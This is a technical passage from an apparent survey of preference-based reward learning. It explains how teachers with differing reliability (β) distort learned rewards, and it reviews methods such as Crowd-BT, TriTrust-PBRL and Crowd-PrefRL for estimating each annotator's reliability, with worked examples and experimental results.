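The effect is worse where the stakes are high. Suppose an answer with a clumsy sentence is worth 1 less than a good answer, one with a dangerous drug dose is worth 10 less, and annotators compare each only with the good answer. The reward learned from the half-guessing crowd puts the clumsy answer 1.05 below the good one and the dangerous answer 1.10 below it.

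Shrunken reward gaps also distort average rewards. Suppose one policy improves 60% of responses by 1 and another improves 40% by 2. The true average gains are 0.6 and 0.8, but the fitted gains are 0.63 and 0.44. A developer who chooses the policy with the higher average fitted reward therefore picks the worse one, even though the reward model orders every pair of responses correctly.

Skalse and Abate (2022) proved a general version of this point in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on estimating rewards from observed behaviour. They showed that only three kinds of change to a reward, alone or combined, leave the ranking of all policies intact. The first multiplies the reward by a positive constant. The second, potential shaping, adds bonuses and deductions that cancel out along the way, whatever the policy does. The third moves reward between the possible outcomes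 of an action without changing the action's average reward. Squeezing large gaps more than small ones is not one of these changes, so it must change the order of some pairs of policies.

In their survey of the statistics of RLHF, Liu and colleagues note that a reward model can be accurate on average over the collected comparisons and still lead to a poor policy. Testing the model on held-out comparisons from the same crowd would not reveal the shrinkage, because the same guessers answered those too.

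### Uneven assignment can reverse the order

So far every pair has had the same mixture of teachers. Now suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. A careless teacher with β = 0.2 makes all the comparisons of A with C, and a careful teacher with β = 2 makes all the comparisons of B with C. The careless teacher picks A 60% of the time, which gives log odds of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The careful teacher picks B 88% of the time, which gives log odds of 2 × 1 = 2. With C's reward set to 0, the fitted rewards are 0.4 for A and 2 for B.

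More answers only reduce the uncertainty around these values. If the reference policy produces the three items equally often, training on these values with λ = 1 gives a policy that produces A 15% of the time, B 75% and C 10%. Training on the true rewards would give 67%, 24% and 9%.

The reversal can also happen with less extreme teachers. A's true reward is twice as far above C's as B's is, so B is ranked above A once B's teacher has more than twice the β of A's teacher. Having each teacher answer half the questions on both pairs prevents the reversal without adding questions. The fitted values are then 1.33 for A and 0.92 for B, though the gaps are still distorted.

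In language-model training, one annotator often ranks all the responses to a prompt, as in the InstructGPT project. A careless annotator shrinks the score gaps on that prompt but doesn't change the order. The order can still come out wrong on a new prompt, because the reward model learns from all prompts at once. Suppose the model adds up points for accuracy and tone, and a response deserves 2 points for being accurate and 1 for being polite. If responses differ in accuracy only on the careless teacher's prompts, and in tone only on the careful teacher's, the fitted weights are again 0.4 for accuracy and 2 for tone. On a new prompt, the model will then score a polite but wrong answer above an accurate but blunt one, even though each teacher would prefer the accurate one more often than not.

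Such assignments are common because it is practical to send work to people who know the language or the subject. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, cite the summarisation project of Stiennon and colleagues, whose annotators trained on either Reddit posts or CNN articles and so specialised in one or the other.

### Reliability that depends on the question

A single β can't describe a specialist, so Daniels-Koch and Freedman keep the Boltzmann rule but replace the number with a function, β(i, j), of the pair the teacher sees. Each teacher has their own β function, which the algorithm doesn't know. The resulting task, which they call the expertise problem, is to choose teachers and questions so that the trained system performs well under the true reward. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous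 Human Feedback*, use a related model in which reliability depends on information about the teacher, such as age or other background. The ordinary pooled fit is the special case where reliability is constant.

Random assignment helps less here than it did before, because it spreads careless people evenly over the questions but doesn't make any question easier. If the whole crowd has β = 0.2 on tax law and β = 2 on cooking, a real difference of 2 between two tax answers is learned as 0.4, and a difference of 1 between two recipes is learned as 2. The pooled data look the same as they would if people hardly cared which tax answer they got.

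For their experiments, Daniels-Koch and Freedman gave each simulated teacher a bell-shaped β function,

β(i, j) = a · exp(−‖b([g(i), g(j)] − c)‖²),

where g describes which region of the task a clip of behaviour comes from. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, but calls it a Gaussian kernel.) The centre c is the teacher's speciality, b sets how quickly expertise falls off with distance from it, and a is the peak, which they set to 1. They spaced the centres evenly over the range of g. They chose the widths so that, when both clips come from the same region, at least one teacher is reliable enough to train a nearly optimal agent.

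The formula depends on both clips, so a teacher can know one of them well and still be a poor judge of the pair. When two clips come from distant regions, the pair may lie far from every teacher's centre. Daniels-Koch and Freedman call such a pair an inter-domain query. A language-model equivalent would be asking a crowd of lawyers and doctors to choose between a reply that is right about the law but wrong about the medicine and a reply that is the reverse. Choosing the best available teacher doesn't help much with such a question, but asking a different question might.

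### The experiment with four simulated specialists

Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested the effect with PEBBLE, a 2021 algorithm that trains an agent and its reward model together, collecting comparisons of the agent's behaviour during training. They used two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk, in which an episode can earn at most 1,000 points. Four synthetic teachers made the comparisons. In one condition the algorithm picked a teacher at random for each comparison, and in the others it picked the teacher with the highest β for that pair.

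The experiments also varied how the algorithm picked pairs. PEBBLE's reward model is a group of networks, and disagreement sampling selects the pairs on which their predictions differ most. Similarity sampling selects pairs of clips with close values of g, to avoid questions that no teacher is an expert on. A hybrid method combines the two scores. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final episode reward over five runs.

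| Teacher | Choice of pairs | Balancing a pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Disagreement | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most expert | Disagreement | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most expert | Similarity | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most expert | Hybrid | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Asking the most expert teacher more than tripled the reward for walking, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The reward for balancing nearly doubled, but the evidence is weak because the runs varied so much. With five runs in each condition, the 360-point difference has a standard error of about 210.

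The results for choosing similar pairs are even less clear. Similarity sampling did slightly better than disagreement sampling on walking and worse on balancing, where its early gain faded. Daniels-Koch and Freedman suggest that it favoured uninformative questions. Two nearly identical clips differ so little in reward that even an expert's answer is nearly random. The hybrid method had the highest average on balancing and kept its early gain. None of the differences between the three methods is large compared with the spread between runs.

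The algorithm could also look up each teacher's β for each pair, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman say is not feasible with people, whose expertise isn't directly visible. The scores for expert selection therefore show roughly how much perfect knowledge of expertise could help, not what a usable method would achieve. The simulated teachers also followed the Boltzmann rule exactly and had specialities of equal size. Real specialists may be confidently wrong outside their field, which no β above zero can represent.

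The experiment also doesn't show whether the single-teacher assumption itself causes the poor results, because asking experts both reduces mistakes and brings the answers closer to having a constant β. A useful control would have been a crowd of identical teachers who make as many mistakes overall as the randomly chosen specialists did. If PEBBLE did equally badly with them, the problem would be the amount of noise, and a better model of who made which mistakes would help little except in choosing whom to ask.

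*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) tested PEBBLE with a different mixture of four simulated teachers, averaging over ten runs. Three teachers always had β = 1, and the fourth either guessed or had β = −1, which means it picked the worse item as reliably as the others picked the better one. Each teacher judged a separate set of pairs. On a task of sweeping an object into a goal, ordinary PEBBLE still learned with one guesser, though its final performance was below that of a method that estimates each teacher's reliability. With the reversed teacher, PEBBLE hardly succeeded at all. Its performance also fell sharply with the reversed teacher on a door-opening task.

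The averaging formula explains why a reversed teacher does more damage than a guesser. If the four teachers get equal shares of comparable pairs, the reversed teacher cancels out one of the reliable ones, which leaves P = 0.25 + 0.5σ(d), the same result that two guessers among four would give. This probability is still above 50% whenever d is positive, so the order would survive with unlimited and balanced data. PEBBLE had neither unlimited nor balanced data. It chooses its next questions from the behaviour of a policy trained on the current reward, so errors in that reward also affect later data, as Hosseini and colleagues point out.

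### What theory says about wrong models of people

Most theory on this subject deals with demonstrations, in which a person performs the task, so its results apply to comparisons only by analogy. Skalse and Abate studied a learner with unlimited data that assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational, and asked which departures from that assumption are harmless. If the person is Boltzmann-rational but with a different β than the learner assumes, the learned reward still ranks all policies correctly. No other departure has this guarantee. Two follow-up papers, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), restate the result for β.

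A second theorem by Skalse and Abate sets a weaker standard, which requires only that the learned reward have the same best policies as the true one. The Boltzmann model meets it whenever the person has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best ones. Teachers who share a reward but have different positive values of β meet this condition as a group, because each of them favours the best actions and so their average does too. But the average of several Boltzmann curves is not a Boltzmann curve, so the stronger guarantee no longer holds. Similarly, in the calculation for comparisons, the learned reward ranked the options correctly but got the gaps between them wrong.

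A small error in the model of a person's behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that, in tasks with continuous actions, a person can behave almost exactly as the model assumes in every state and still give demonstrations that lead to a badly wrong reward. Their proof constructs such a person by changing the behaviour at precisely the actions that end up in the dataset, which they consider unlikely in practice. But they also proved that if the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward's parameters, for both the real person and the model, then the expected squared error in those parameters is at most a constant times the divergence between the person and the model.

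Experiments tested the relationship in small grid worlds and in a game of landing a spacecraft. Some simulated people misjudged how their actions would turn out, some were short-sighted and some were still learning to play. Another experiment used a policy trained to imitate ten real players. In each case the reward error shrank as the assumed model came closer to the actual behaviour. This suggests that improving a model of teachers can help even if the model remains imperfect, but the proof doesn't cover a crowd with guessers. The logarithm of 0.25 + 0.5σ(4d) is not concave when d is far below zero, because guessers keep picking a bad item at the same rate however bad it gets.

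*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) simulated a learner that starts with a range of possible rewards and updates on a handful of answers, and found that assuming too high a β did more harm than assuming one that was too low. When a person makes a mistake, the probability the model gives that answer under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, so a few mistakes can rule out the true reward. Too low a β only makes the learner slower to commit. A single β fitted to pooled answers is too high for careless teachers and too low for careful ones, and the first error does more of the damage. Erring on the low side helps only if something else limits the size of the rewards, because in the ordinary fit the scores grow to make up for a lower β.

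Other mistakes about people can do more harm than a wrong β. In simulations for *Human irrationality* (2021), the inferred reward was far less accurate when the learner treated every person as Boltzmann-rational than when it knew their type of irrationality. For example, a short-sighted person may choose a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to see a large one. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality then infers that the two rewards are worth about the same.

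Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied learners that are wrong about which options a person had. For example, if a shopper buys expensive peanuts because they didn't notice the cheap packet, the learner may conclude that the shopper likes paying more. In the paper's grid-world simulations, such errors usually made no difference to the final behaviour, and under certain symmetrical conditions they cancel out on average. But when the person's choice was the worst of the options the learner assumed, the learner inferred the opposite of what the person wanted. The most harmful class of error had a mean loss of about 2.1, compared with 0.2 or less for the two classes most like it. Preference comparisons avoid much of this risk because the two options are recorded. The risk returns when a teacher judges something other than the recorded options,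 such as only the first paragraph of each response.

### When one β is good enough

We can use the averaging formula to calculate how much the spread in β matters. The average β is 1 in the first four crowds below and 0.9 in the last.

| Crowd | True gap of 1 | True gap of 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has β = 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Half 0.8, half 1.2 | 0.99 | 1.94 | 1.96 |
| Half 0.5, half 1.5 | 0.94 | 1.67 | 1.77 |
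| Half 0, half 2 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 1.31 |
| One in ten guesses, the rest have β = 1 | 0.89 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

With random assignment, even a threefold difference in β between two halves of the crowd changes the ratio of the gaps by only about a tenth. Most projects could tolerate this error, since the choice of λ is hardly more precise. A large group of guessers is much more harmful, and because of the cap, even a small group matters where differences are extreme. So it makes sense to look for guessers first and worry less about whether one attentive annotator is somewhat better than another.

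Who judges which items deserves at least as much attention as how much the teachers differ in reliability. A threefold difference in β is tolerable when all the teachers judge a similar mix of items, but it can reverse the order of two items if each half of the crowd judges only one of them. A team that needs specialists can still send some questions from every topic to several people and include some that directly compare the topics' typical strengths.

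Neither measure helps on topics where every teacher guesses. The fitted reward gaps on those topics are close to zero whatever the true gaps are, so training leaves the policy close to the reference policy there, unless the reward model generalizes from other topics.

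## Estimating each teacher's reliability from the answers

If a dataset records who gave each answer, a team can estimate how reliable each teacher is without an answer key. The team estimates the rewards from everyone's answers, then checks how well each teacher's answers fit those rewards. Teachers whose answers fit well get more weight in the next estimate of the rewards. The methods below differ mainly in the kind of mistakes they assume teachers make.

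### From error rates to rewards

Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published the basic procedure in 1979 for questions whose correct answers are unknown. It starts with the majority answer to each question and estimates each person's error rate against those answers. It then recalculates the probable answer to each question, giving more weight to people with low error rates, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. For a yes-or-no question, someone who is right with probability p gets a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). A person who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the first person outvotes five of the second kind.

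This procedure assumes that a given person finds every question equally hard, and it produces no scores for the items. Xi Chen and colleagues addressed both problems in 2013 with Crowd-BT, which Chen, Jiao and Lin (2016), in *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing*, describe as a combination of the Bradley-Terry and Dawid-Skene models. Teacher k follows the Bradley-Terry choice with probability η_k and reverses it otherwise:

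P(k picks i over j) = η_k · σ(r(i) − r(j)) + (1 − η_k) · σ(r(j) − r(i)).

A teacher with η = 1 follows the ordinary model, one with η = 0.5 guesses, and one with η = 0 always reverses the choice. When comparisons are sparse, an item that wins all its comparisons would get an infinite score. Crowd-BT prevents this by adding an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item, as Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues explain in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019).

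The alternative is to give each teacher k their own β_k, so that the probability that they prefer item i to item j is σ(β_k · (r(i) − r(j))). *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) takes this approach and allows negative values for teachers who systematically pick the worse item.

The two models make different predictions when one response is clearly better. A teacher with β = 0.5 and a Crowd-BT teacher with η = 0.765 both pick the better response 62% of the time when the gap in reward is 1. At a gap of 4, the first teacher does so 88% of the time and the second 76%. At a gap of 8, the first reaches 98% and the second is still at 76%. A low β therefore describes a teacher who reads both responses but misses small differences, and a low η describes one who sometimes doesn't read them. A team can see which model fits better by checking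 whether a teacher's mistakes disappear on the easiest questions.

*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) uses a third formula, in which a teacher follows the Bradley-Terry model with probability q and otherwise picks either answer with equal probability. This is Crowd-BT with q = 2η − 1, except that it cannot represent a teacher who does worse than chance.

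### One round with three teachers

Suppose three teachers compare three styles of answer, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Teachers 1 and 2 have β = 1. Teacher 3 guesses and works fast, and therefore makes most of the comparisons between A and C.

| Teacher | Picks A over C | Picks B over C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 of 100 | 73 of 100 |
| 2 | 88 of 100 | 73 of 100 |
| 3 | 200 of 400 | not asked |

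1. Set every β to 1 and fit the scores. This is the pooled fit. With C's score at 0, A's score is the log odds of 376 wins in 600, which is 0.52, and B's is the log odds of 146 wins in 200, which is 0.99. B ranks above A, which is wrong.
2. Keep these scores and fit each teacher's β. Teacher 3 picked A and C equally often, so the best value is 0. For teachers 1 and 2 it is 1.57.
3. Keep the β values and fit the scores again. Teacher 3's answers no longer matter, because a teacher with β = 0 is equally likely to give any answer whatever the scores are. The other two teachers' log odds for A over C are 1.99, which must equal 1.57 times A's score, so A gets 1.27. B gets 0.63 in the same way.

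A now ranks above B and is twice as far from C, as it should be. A second round changes nothing here, because teacher 3's answers split exactly in half. A real guesser's β would be estimated at slightly above or below zero, and the estimates would take several rounds to settle.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, turn steps 2 and 3 into explicit formulas. For each answer, let d be the current score of the chosen item minus that of the rejected one, let x = β_k · d, and let κ = tanh(x/2)/(2x). The factor κ is 1/4 when x is zero and shrinks as the model becomes more confident in either direction. The new reliability of teacher k is

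β_k = Σ d / (2 Σ κd²),

summed over that teacher's answers. The numerator grows when the teacher picks the item with the higher score and shrinks when they pick the other. It is therefore near zero for a guesser and negative for someone who reverses their choices. In the example, the first update moves teachers 1 and 2 from 1 to 1.45, and repeating it with the same scores takes them to 1.57. Once the β values are set, the scores follow from a system of linear equations.

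Each round makes the recorded answers at least as probable as before, but the procedure can stop at a solution that isn't the best. Jin and colleagues take small gradient steps instead, and they proved that their method converges quickly if it starts close enough to the true values.

With a neural reward model, the standard loss changes only slightly. Each term becomes −log σ(β_k · (r(chosen) − r(rejected))), and training adjusts one extra number per teacher, β_k, along with the network's weights.

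### Scale and sign

As with a single teacher, the answers can't determine the common scale of β and the rewards, but any convention can set it. A team can choose a reference teacher and set their β to 1. Shejole and colleagues give the rewards a mean of zero and a root-mean-square of 1. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests setting the average β to 1. These conventions only choose a unit, so a β of 0.8 in one project isn't comparable to a β of 0.8 in another. Crowd-BT doesn't have this problem because the rewards always enter its logistic function at the same scale.

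If β can be negative, the sign of the rewards is ambiguous too, because reversing the sign of every reward and every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Crowd-BT has the same ambiguity, since reversing every reward and replacing each η with 1 − η also changes nothing. The sign matters far more than the scale, because a policy trained on rewards with the wrong sign is optimized for what the teachers most dislike. Testing on held-out answers from the same teachers can't reveal the mistake, because both signs predict those answers equally well.

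The usual remedy is to assume that most teachers are reliable and start the estimation from values that favour them. Jin and colleagues start with every β at 1. Hosseini and colleagues also start with equal reliabilities, as well as equal rewards, so the first step is an ordinary pooled fit and the majority determines its direction. They tested this on simulated answers with 200 random seeds per crowd.

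| Crowd | Correct sign, rewards start equal | Correct sign, rewards start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten teachers in every possible mixture, the method started from equal rewards and found the correct sign about 99% of the time when reliable teachers outnumbered reversed ones. The last row of the table shows that the method follows the majority even when it is wrong.

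Gold questions, whose answers the team already knows, remove the need for this assumption. Crowd-BT originally used them to set its starting values, according to Shejole and colleagues. A few dozen obvious questions should be enough to settle the sign alone, because there are only two possibilities. A trusted reference teacher can also settle it if the team fixes that teacher's β at a positive value. Restricting every β to positive values works too, but then the model can only ignore a reversed teacher's answers, not learn from them.

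### How much overlap the teachers need

Hosseini and colleagues proved that the answers determine the rewards and the β values, apart from scale, sign and the zero point, if two conditions hold. The comparisons must link all the items, directly or through other items, and shared pairs must link all the teachers. Two teachers are linked if both have judged the same two items and those two items differ in reward. Teachers who guess don't count towards either condition.

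Without overlap, the estimation can fail completely, because we can't tell a teacher's β apart from the size of the gaps they judged. In the three-teacher example, we could recover the guesser's β because the other two teachers had also compared A with C.

Shared pairs are sufficient for comparing teachers' reliability, but they aren't always necessary. Suppose one teacher has established the gap between B and C, and a second teacher compares each of them with a new item, D. The second teacher's log odds for B over D minus their log odds for C over D equals their β times the gap between B and C. Since the first teacher has already established that gap, this gives the second teacher's β relative to the first's. A shared neural network can also connect teachers who have judged different responses, and Hosseini and colleagues relied on this in their robot experiments. Their theorem doesn't cover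 that case, and how well it works depends on how similar the responses are.

Each teacher must also answer enough questions. For a teacher with β = 1 and pairs with a gap of 1, the standard error of β is about 0.5 after 20 answers and 0.23 after 100, even if the rewards are known exactly. Twenty answers therefore barely distinguish an average teacher from a guesser. Shejole and colleagues simulated 25,000 comparisons of 200 items and divided them among 500 to 8,000 workers, so the number of answers per worker ranged from 50 down to about three. Every method ranked the items less accurately as that number fell, and Crowd-BT declined much faster than their own method. Their method and that of Aczel and colleagues both use prior distributions so that a handful of answers doesn't produce an extreme estimate.

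Freedman and colleagues propose a simpler procedure that compares the teachers' log odds on one pair that they all answer many times, without estimating the rewards. In 100 simulations with two teachers, one with β = 0.01 and the other with β = 1, the mean squared error was 0.061 after rescaling the larger estimate to 1. This is a typical error of about 0.25, which is accurate enough to identify a guesser but not to rank two fairly careful teachers. People would remember a pair they had seen many times, so in practice the team would need a set of different pairs with similar reward gaps. The formula also gives an infinite β for anyone who never makes a mistake on those pairs.

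Freedman and colleagues simulated a vaccine trial in which they assumed the gap was known. They treated three kinds of COVID-19 test as teachers and calculated their β values from published sensitivity figures, obtaining 0.36 for symptom surveys, 1.32 for antigen tests and 2.54 for laboratory PCR tests.

### How much it helps to rank items

Shejole and colleagues compared their method with seven others on two datasets with known answers. In the first, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgments about which of two faces was older. In the second, 624 workers made 11,763 judgments about which of two passages was harder to read. The table gives the share of item pairs that each method put in the right order.

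| Method | Faces | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, pooled | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Own β, Jin and colleagues | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| Own β, Shejole and colleagues | 79.21% | 69.59% |

Estimating reliability improved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points on the faces. The publishers of that dataset had removed workers who failed on pairs with a large age difference, so few bad workers remained. The gain was larger on the passages, where nobody reported such filtering, and Crowd-BT did best there. The methods that estimate reliability differ too little in accuracy to favour one on that basis. Speed may matter more, since Shejole's method took 7 seconds on the faces, Jin's took 83 and Crowd-BT took 138.

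Shejole and colleagues then added artificial workers to the face data until they made up 44% of the crowd. Some guessed, some always chose the same side of the screen, and some reversed their answers. The pooled fit got much worse, while the methods that estimate each worker's β lost little accuracy.

Aczel and colleagues found a similar pattern with real people who judged the output of 28 image-compression systems. They resampled the raters 10,000 times and recorded how often each method picked the winner of an official competition. Their method picked it 99.9% of the time with raters who had passed tests of eyesight and screen quality, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit picked it 98.9% of the time. With unscreened raters, their method picked it 61% of the time, Crowd-BT 32% and Bradley-Terry 24%. The methods' overall rankings hardly differed in quality, so most of the gain was at the top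 of the ranking. A company that sells such rankings funded the data collection and employed two of the researchers.

Modelling reliability can reduce accuracy when teachers are alike and data are scarce. Jin and colleagues simulated nine teachers ranking 20 items and measured the result with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. When three teachers had β = 10 and six had β = 0.25, replacing the pooled fit with separate β values raised τ from 0.88 to 0.96. When all nine had β = 2.5 and answered only a fifth of the questions, the same change lowered τ slightly, from 0.820 to 0.807. Xie and colleagues proved that separate β values give more precise scores whenever reliability varies, but the proof applies in the limit of large samples and assumes the teachers follow the model.

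### Training a policy with estimated reliabilities

Hosseini and colleagues built their estimator, TriTrust-PBRL, into PEBBLE, which trains an agent and its reward model together. TriTrust-PBRL learns a trust value for each teacher, which plays the role of β, and rescales these values so that the largest absolute value is 1. It gives less weight in reward training to teachers whose trust is near zero. The researchers compared it with ordinary PEBBLE and with RIME and MCP, two methods that guard against bad individual answers but don't track which teacher gave each answer.

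With three reliable teachers and one whose preferences were reversed, TriTrust-PBRL reached about 85% success on the task of sweeping an object into a goal. An agent trained on the true reward reached 100%, and RIME, the best of the three other methods, levelled off at about half of TriTrust-PBRL's rate. On a running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800 and the other methods scored at most 570. When the fourth teacher guessed instead, TriTrust-PBRL's advantage was smaller on both tasks.

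A teacher who is reliably wrong can be more useful than one who guesses, since the method can reverse their answers. On a walking task with 500 comparisons, a crowd of two reliable teachers, two guessers and one reliably wrong teacher produced an average score of 533. Replacing the reliably wrong teacher with a third guesser lowered the average to 263. The difference had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. The exact figures are uncertain because each crowd had only five runs, but the formula also predicts that the reliably wrong teacher would help more than a guesser.

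Hosseini and colleagues also tried the Crowd-BT formula with the same reward network on the walking task. It learned more slowly, levelled off at about 850 compared with 950 for the full method, and fell to about 700 late in training. The comparison favours TriTrust-PBRL because the simulated teachers answered according to fixed β values, exactly as that method assumes. Crowd-BT might do better with people who sometimes stop paying attention.

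*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) estimates reliability before fitting any reward. Every teacher answers every question, and the method calculates the covariance between each pair of teachers' answers. If teachers make mistakes independently, two careful teachers agree far more often than chance, while a teacher who guesses agrees with the others only about as often as chance. The leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix gives each teacher a weight, and a weighted vote then produces one label per question.

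The researchers tested this on 300 simulated crowds of 7, 11 or 15 teachers, most of whom were wrong 15% to 40% of the time. The weighted vote beat a simple majority in about 90% of the crowds, usually by less than four percentage points. Agents trained on its labels also earned more reward, especially when the teachers differed widely in reliability. But a crowd of 15 must give 15 answers per question, and the researchers didn't compare this with collecting one answer each to 15 times as many questions.

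Hosseini and colleagues summarise several methods that bring the same idea to language models. RAPL (2025) estimates how reliable each judgment is and weights reward-model training accordingly. RE-PO (2026) estimates each annotator's reliability and the probability that each label is correct, and uses both to weight the policy updates. RGPO (2026) estimates annotators' reliability along with a consensus preference, and makes smaller updates where reliable agreement is weak. RAPL lets β vary between questions, while the other two let it vary between people.

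### When a low β means a different preference

All these methods measure how well a teacher agrees with the reward implied by the crowd's answers, so a teacher with different values gets the same estimate as one who is careless or hostile. Bugakova and colleagues note that, when people compare documents, a minority may prefer a different one without being spammers or malicious.

Suppose a dataset compares only correct answers, which are either thorough or brief and either warm or neutral in tone, in every combination. Most teachers want thorough answers and don't care about tone. One teacher cares only about warmth. When two answers differ in thoroughness, the thorough one is equally likely to be the warmer or the cooler one, so this teacher agrees with the majority half the time and gets a β of zero. The reward model then learns nothing from the only teacher who cares about tone. Another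 teacher always prefers the brief answer and gets a negative β, so each of their votes for brevity counts as evidence that thoroughness is better.

The team could distinguish these teachers from bad ones by repeating some questions and adding gold questions, which pair a correct answer with a false one of the same length and tone. The table shows the ideal result, assuming that teachers make no ordinary slips and that the team repeats only pairs on which the teacher has a preference.

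| Teacher | Estimated β | Same answer when asked again | Picks the correct answer over the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Wants warmth | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Wants brevity | Negative | 100% | 100% |
| Confuses the two buttons | Negative | 100% | 0% |

Repeating questions identifies a teacher who guesses, but it can't distinguish a saboteur from a teacher who wants brevity, since both answer consistently. Gold questions, which have known answers, can distinguish the two, as long as the questions concern facts and not taste. If the "right" answer to some gold questions is merely the more thorough one, the teacher who wants brevity will fail them. A saboteur who recognises the gold questions and answers them honestly will still go undetected.

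Flipping also hides how divided the teachers are. Suppose that, of ten teachers with β = 1, six value thorough answers 2 above brief ones and four value them 2 below. The pooled fit puts thorough answers 0.31 ahead, which at least reflects the disagreement. A model that allows negative β puts them 2 ahead, as if all ten teachers agreed. If the team had happened to hire six teachers who preferred brevity and four who didn't, the same model would have put brief answers 2 ahead.

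The experiments with known answers don't test this danger. Faces have a true age and simulated robots have a true reward, so every dissenter in those data is wrong by construction. Aczel and colleagues show that raters with higher estimated quality agree more with the final ranking, with a correlation of 0.72 in the unscreened group. But those estimates helped produce the ranking, so the correlation can't show that the low-scoring raters were poor judges. Some of them agreed with the ranking less than half the time, which looks more like a consistent difference in judgment than guessing.

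Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β may correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, and that a system that relies on them could exclude whole groups. They recommend checking the estimates for such patterns. A team can do this by comparing the average β across groups before using the estimates as weights.

Checking whether teachers with low or negative weights agree with one another also helps distinguish a shared taste from guessing. Chhan and colleagues simulated a hopping robot with 150 teachers, of whom 110 wanted it to run forward and 40 wanted it to jump high. Early in the robot's training, the weights fell into two groups that matched the two goals fairly well. Combining the answers within each group gave labels that were wrong about 1% of the time for the minority and never for the majority. A split like this is a reason to learn a separate reward for each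 group rather than give the minority smaller weights.

Later in training, the two groups became indistinguishable because they gave the same answers. The robot had learned to run and jump together, so attempts that were better at one were usually better at the other. A team that wants to find a minority therefore needs to include comparisons in which one attempt is better on one quality but worse on another.

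## Choosing which teacher to ask, and when

A team that has some idea how reliable its teachers are can use that to choose who answers the next question. In simulations by Daniels-Koch and Freedman, sending each question to the most reliable teacher worked better than choosing one at random. But Barnett and colleagues found that a learner can learn more from a less reliable teacher, because how often a teacher makes mistakes shows how close two alternatives are in value.

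### Picking the teacher by expected error

Barnett and colleagues use a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every reward function it considers possible. Each item i has a list of numerical features, φ_i. Its reward is the weighted sum w · φ_i, and the learner has to find the weights w. When a teacher with rationality β chooses i over j, the learner updates its belief by the rule

new P(w) ∝ P(w) · σ(β w · (φ_i − φ_j)).

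It multiplies the old probability of each set of weights by the probability of the answer under those weights, then rescales the results to add up to one.

At each step the learner draws a random pair of items and works out how much each teacher's answer would be worth.

1. Suppose the teacher chooses i. Calculate the updated belief and its expected error.
2. Do the same for the answer j.
3. Average the two errors, weighting each by how likely that answer is under the current belief.
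4. Repeat this for every teacher, and ask the one with the lowest average.

The true weights are unknown, so the learner averages the error over all possible weights according to their current probabilities. Barnett and colleagues tried two measures of error. With mean squared error, the rule picks the teacher whose answer should leave the smallest variance. With log loss, it picks the teacher whose answer should leave the least entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

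Barnett and colleagues proved that with endless random questions the belief settles on the true weights, provided that every β is positive and finite. In the proof, each answer multiplies the odds of any wrong weights against the true ones by the answer's probability under the wrong weights divided by its probability under the true ones. The logarithm of this ratio averages minus the KL divergence between the two predictions, so the average is negative unless the predictions are identical. The logarithms add up over many answers, so the odds of the wrong weights fall towards zero.

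This is why β must be positive and finite. If β is zero, all weights predict 50%, so the learner learns nothing from the answers. If β is infinite, any two sets of weights that put the items in the same order predict the same answers, so the learner can't learn how large the gaps between items are. The proof also requires a prior that doesn't rule out the true weights, and questions varied enough that no wrong weights make the same predictions as the true ones on all of them. The theorem also holds for randomly chosen teachers, so careful selection can at most make the belief converge sooner.

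### How mistakes show the size of a gap

Suppose it is already known that A is better than B, and the gap between their rewards is equally likely to be 1 or 3. A teacher with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3. If the teacher picks A, the probability of the larger gap rises from 50% to 57%. If the teacher picks B, that probability falls to 15%. On average, an answer provides about 0.07 bits of information about the gap.

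A teacher with β = 10 picks A 99.995% of the time if the gap is 1, and almost always if it is 3. A mistake would nearly prove that the gap is 1, but even with a gap of 1 the teacher makes a mistake only about once in 22,000 answers. A single answer therefore gives, on average, only 0.00002 bits of information about the gap.

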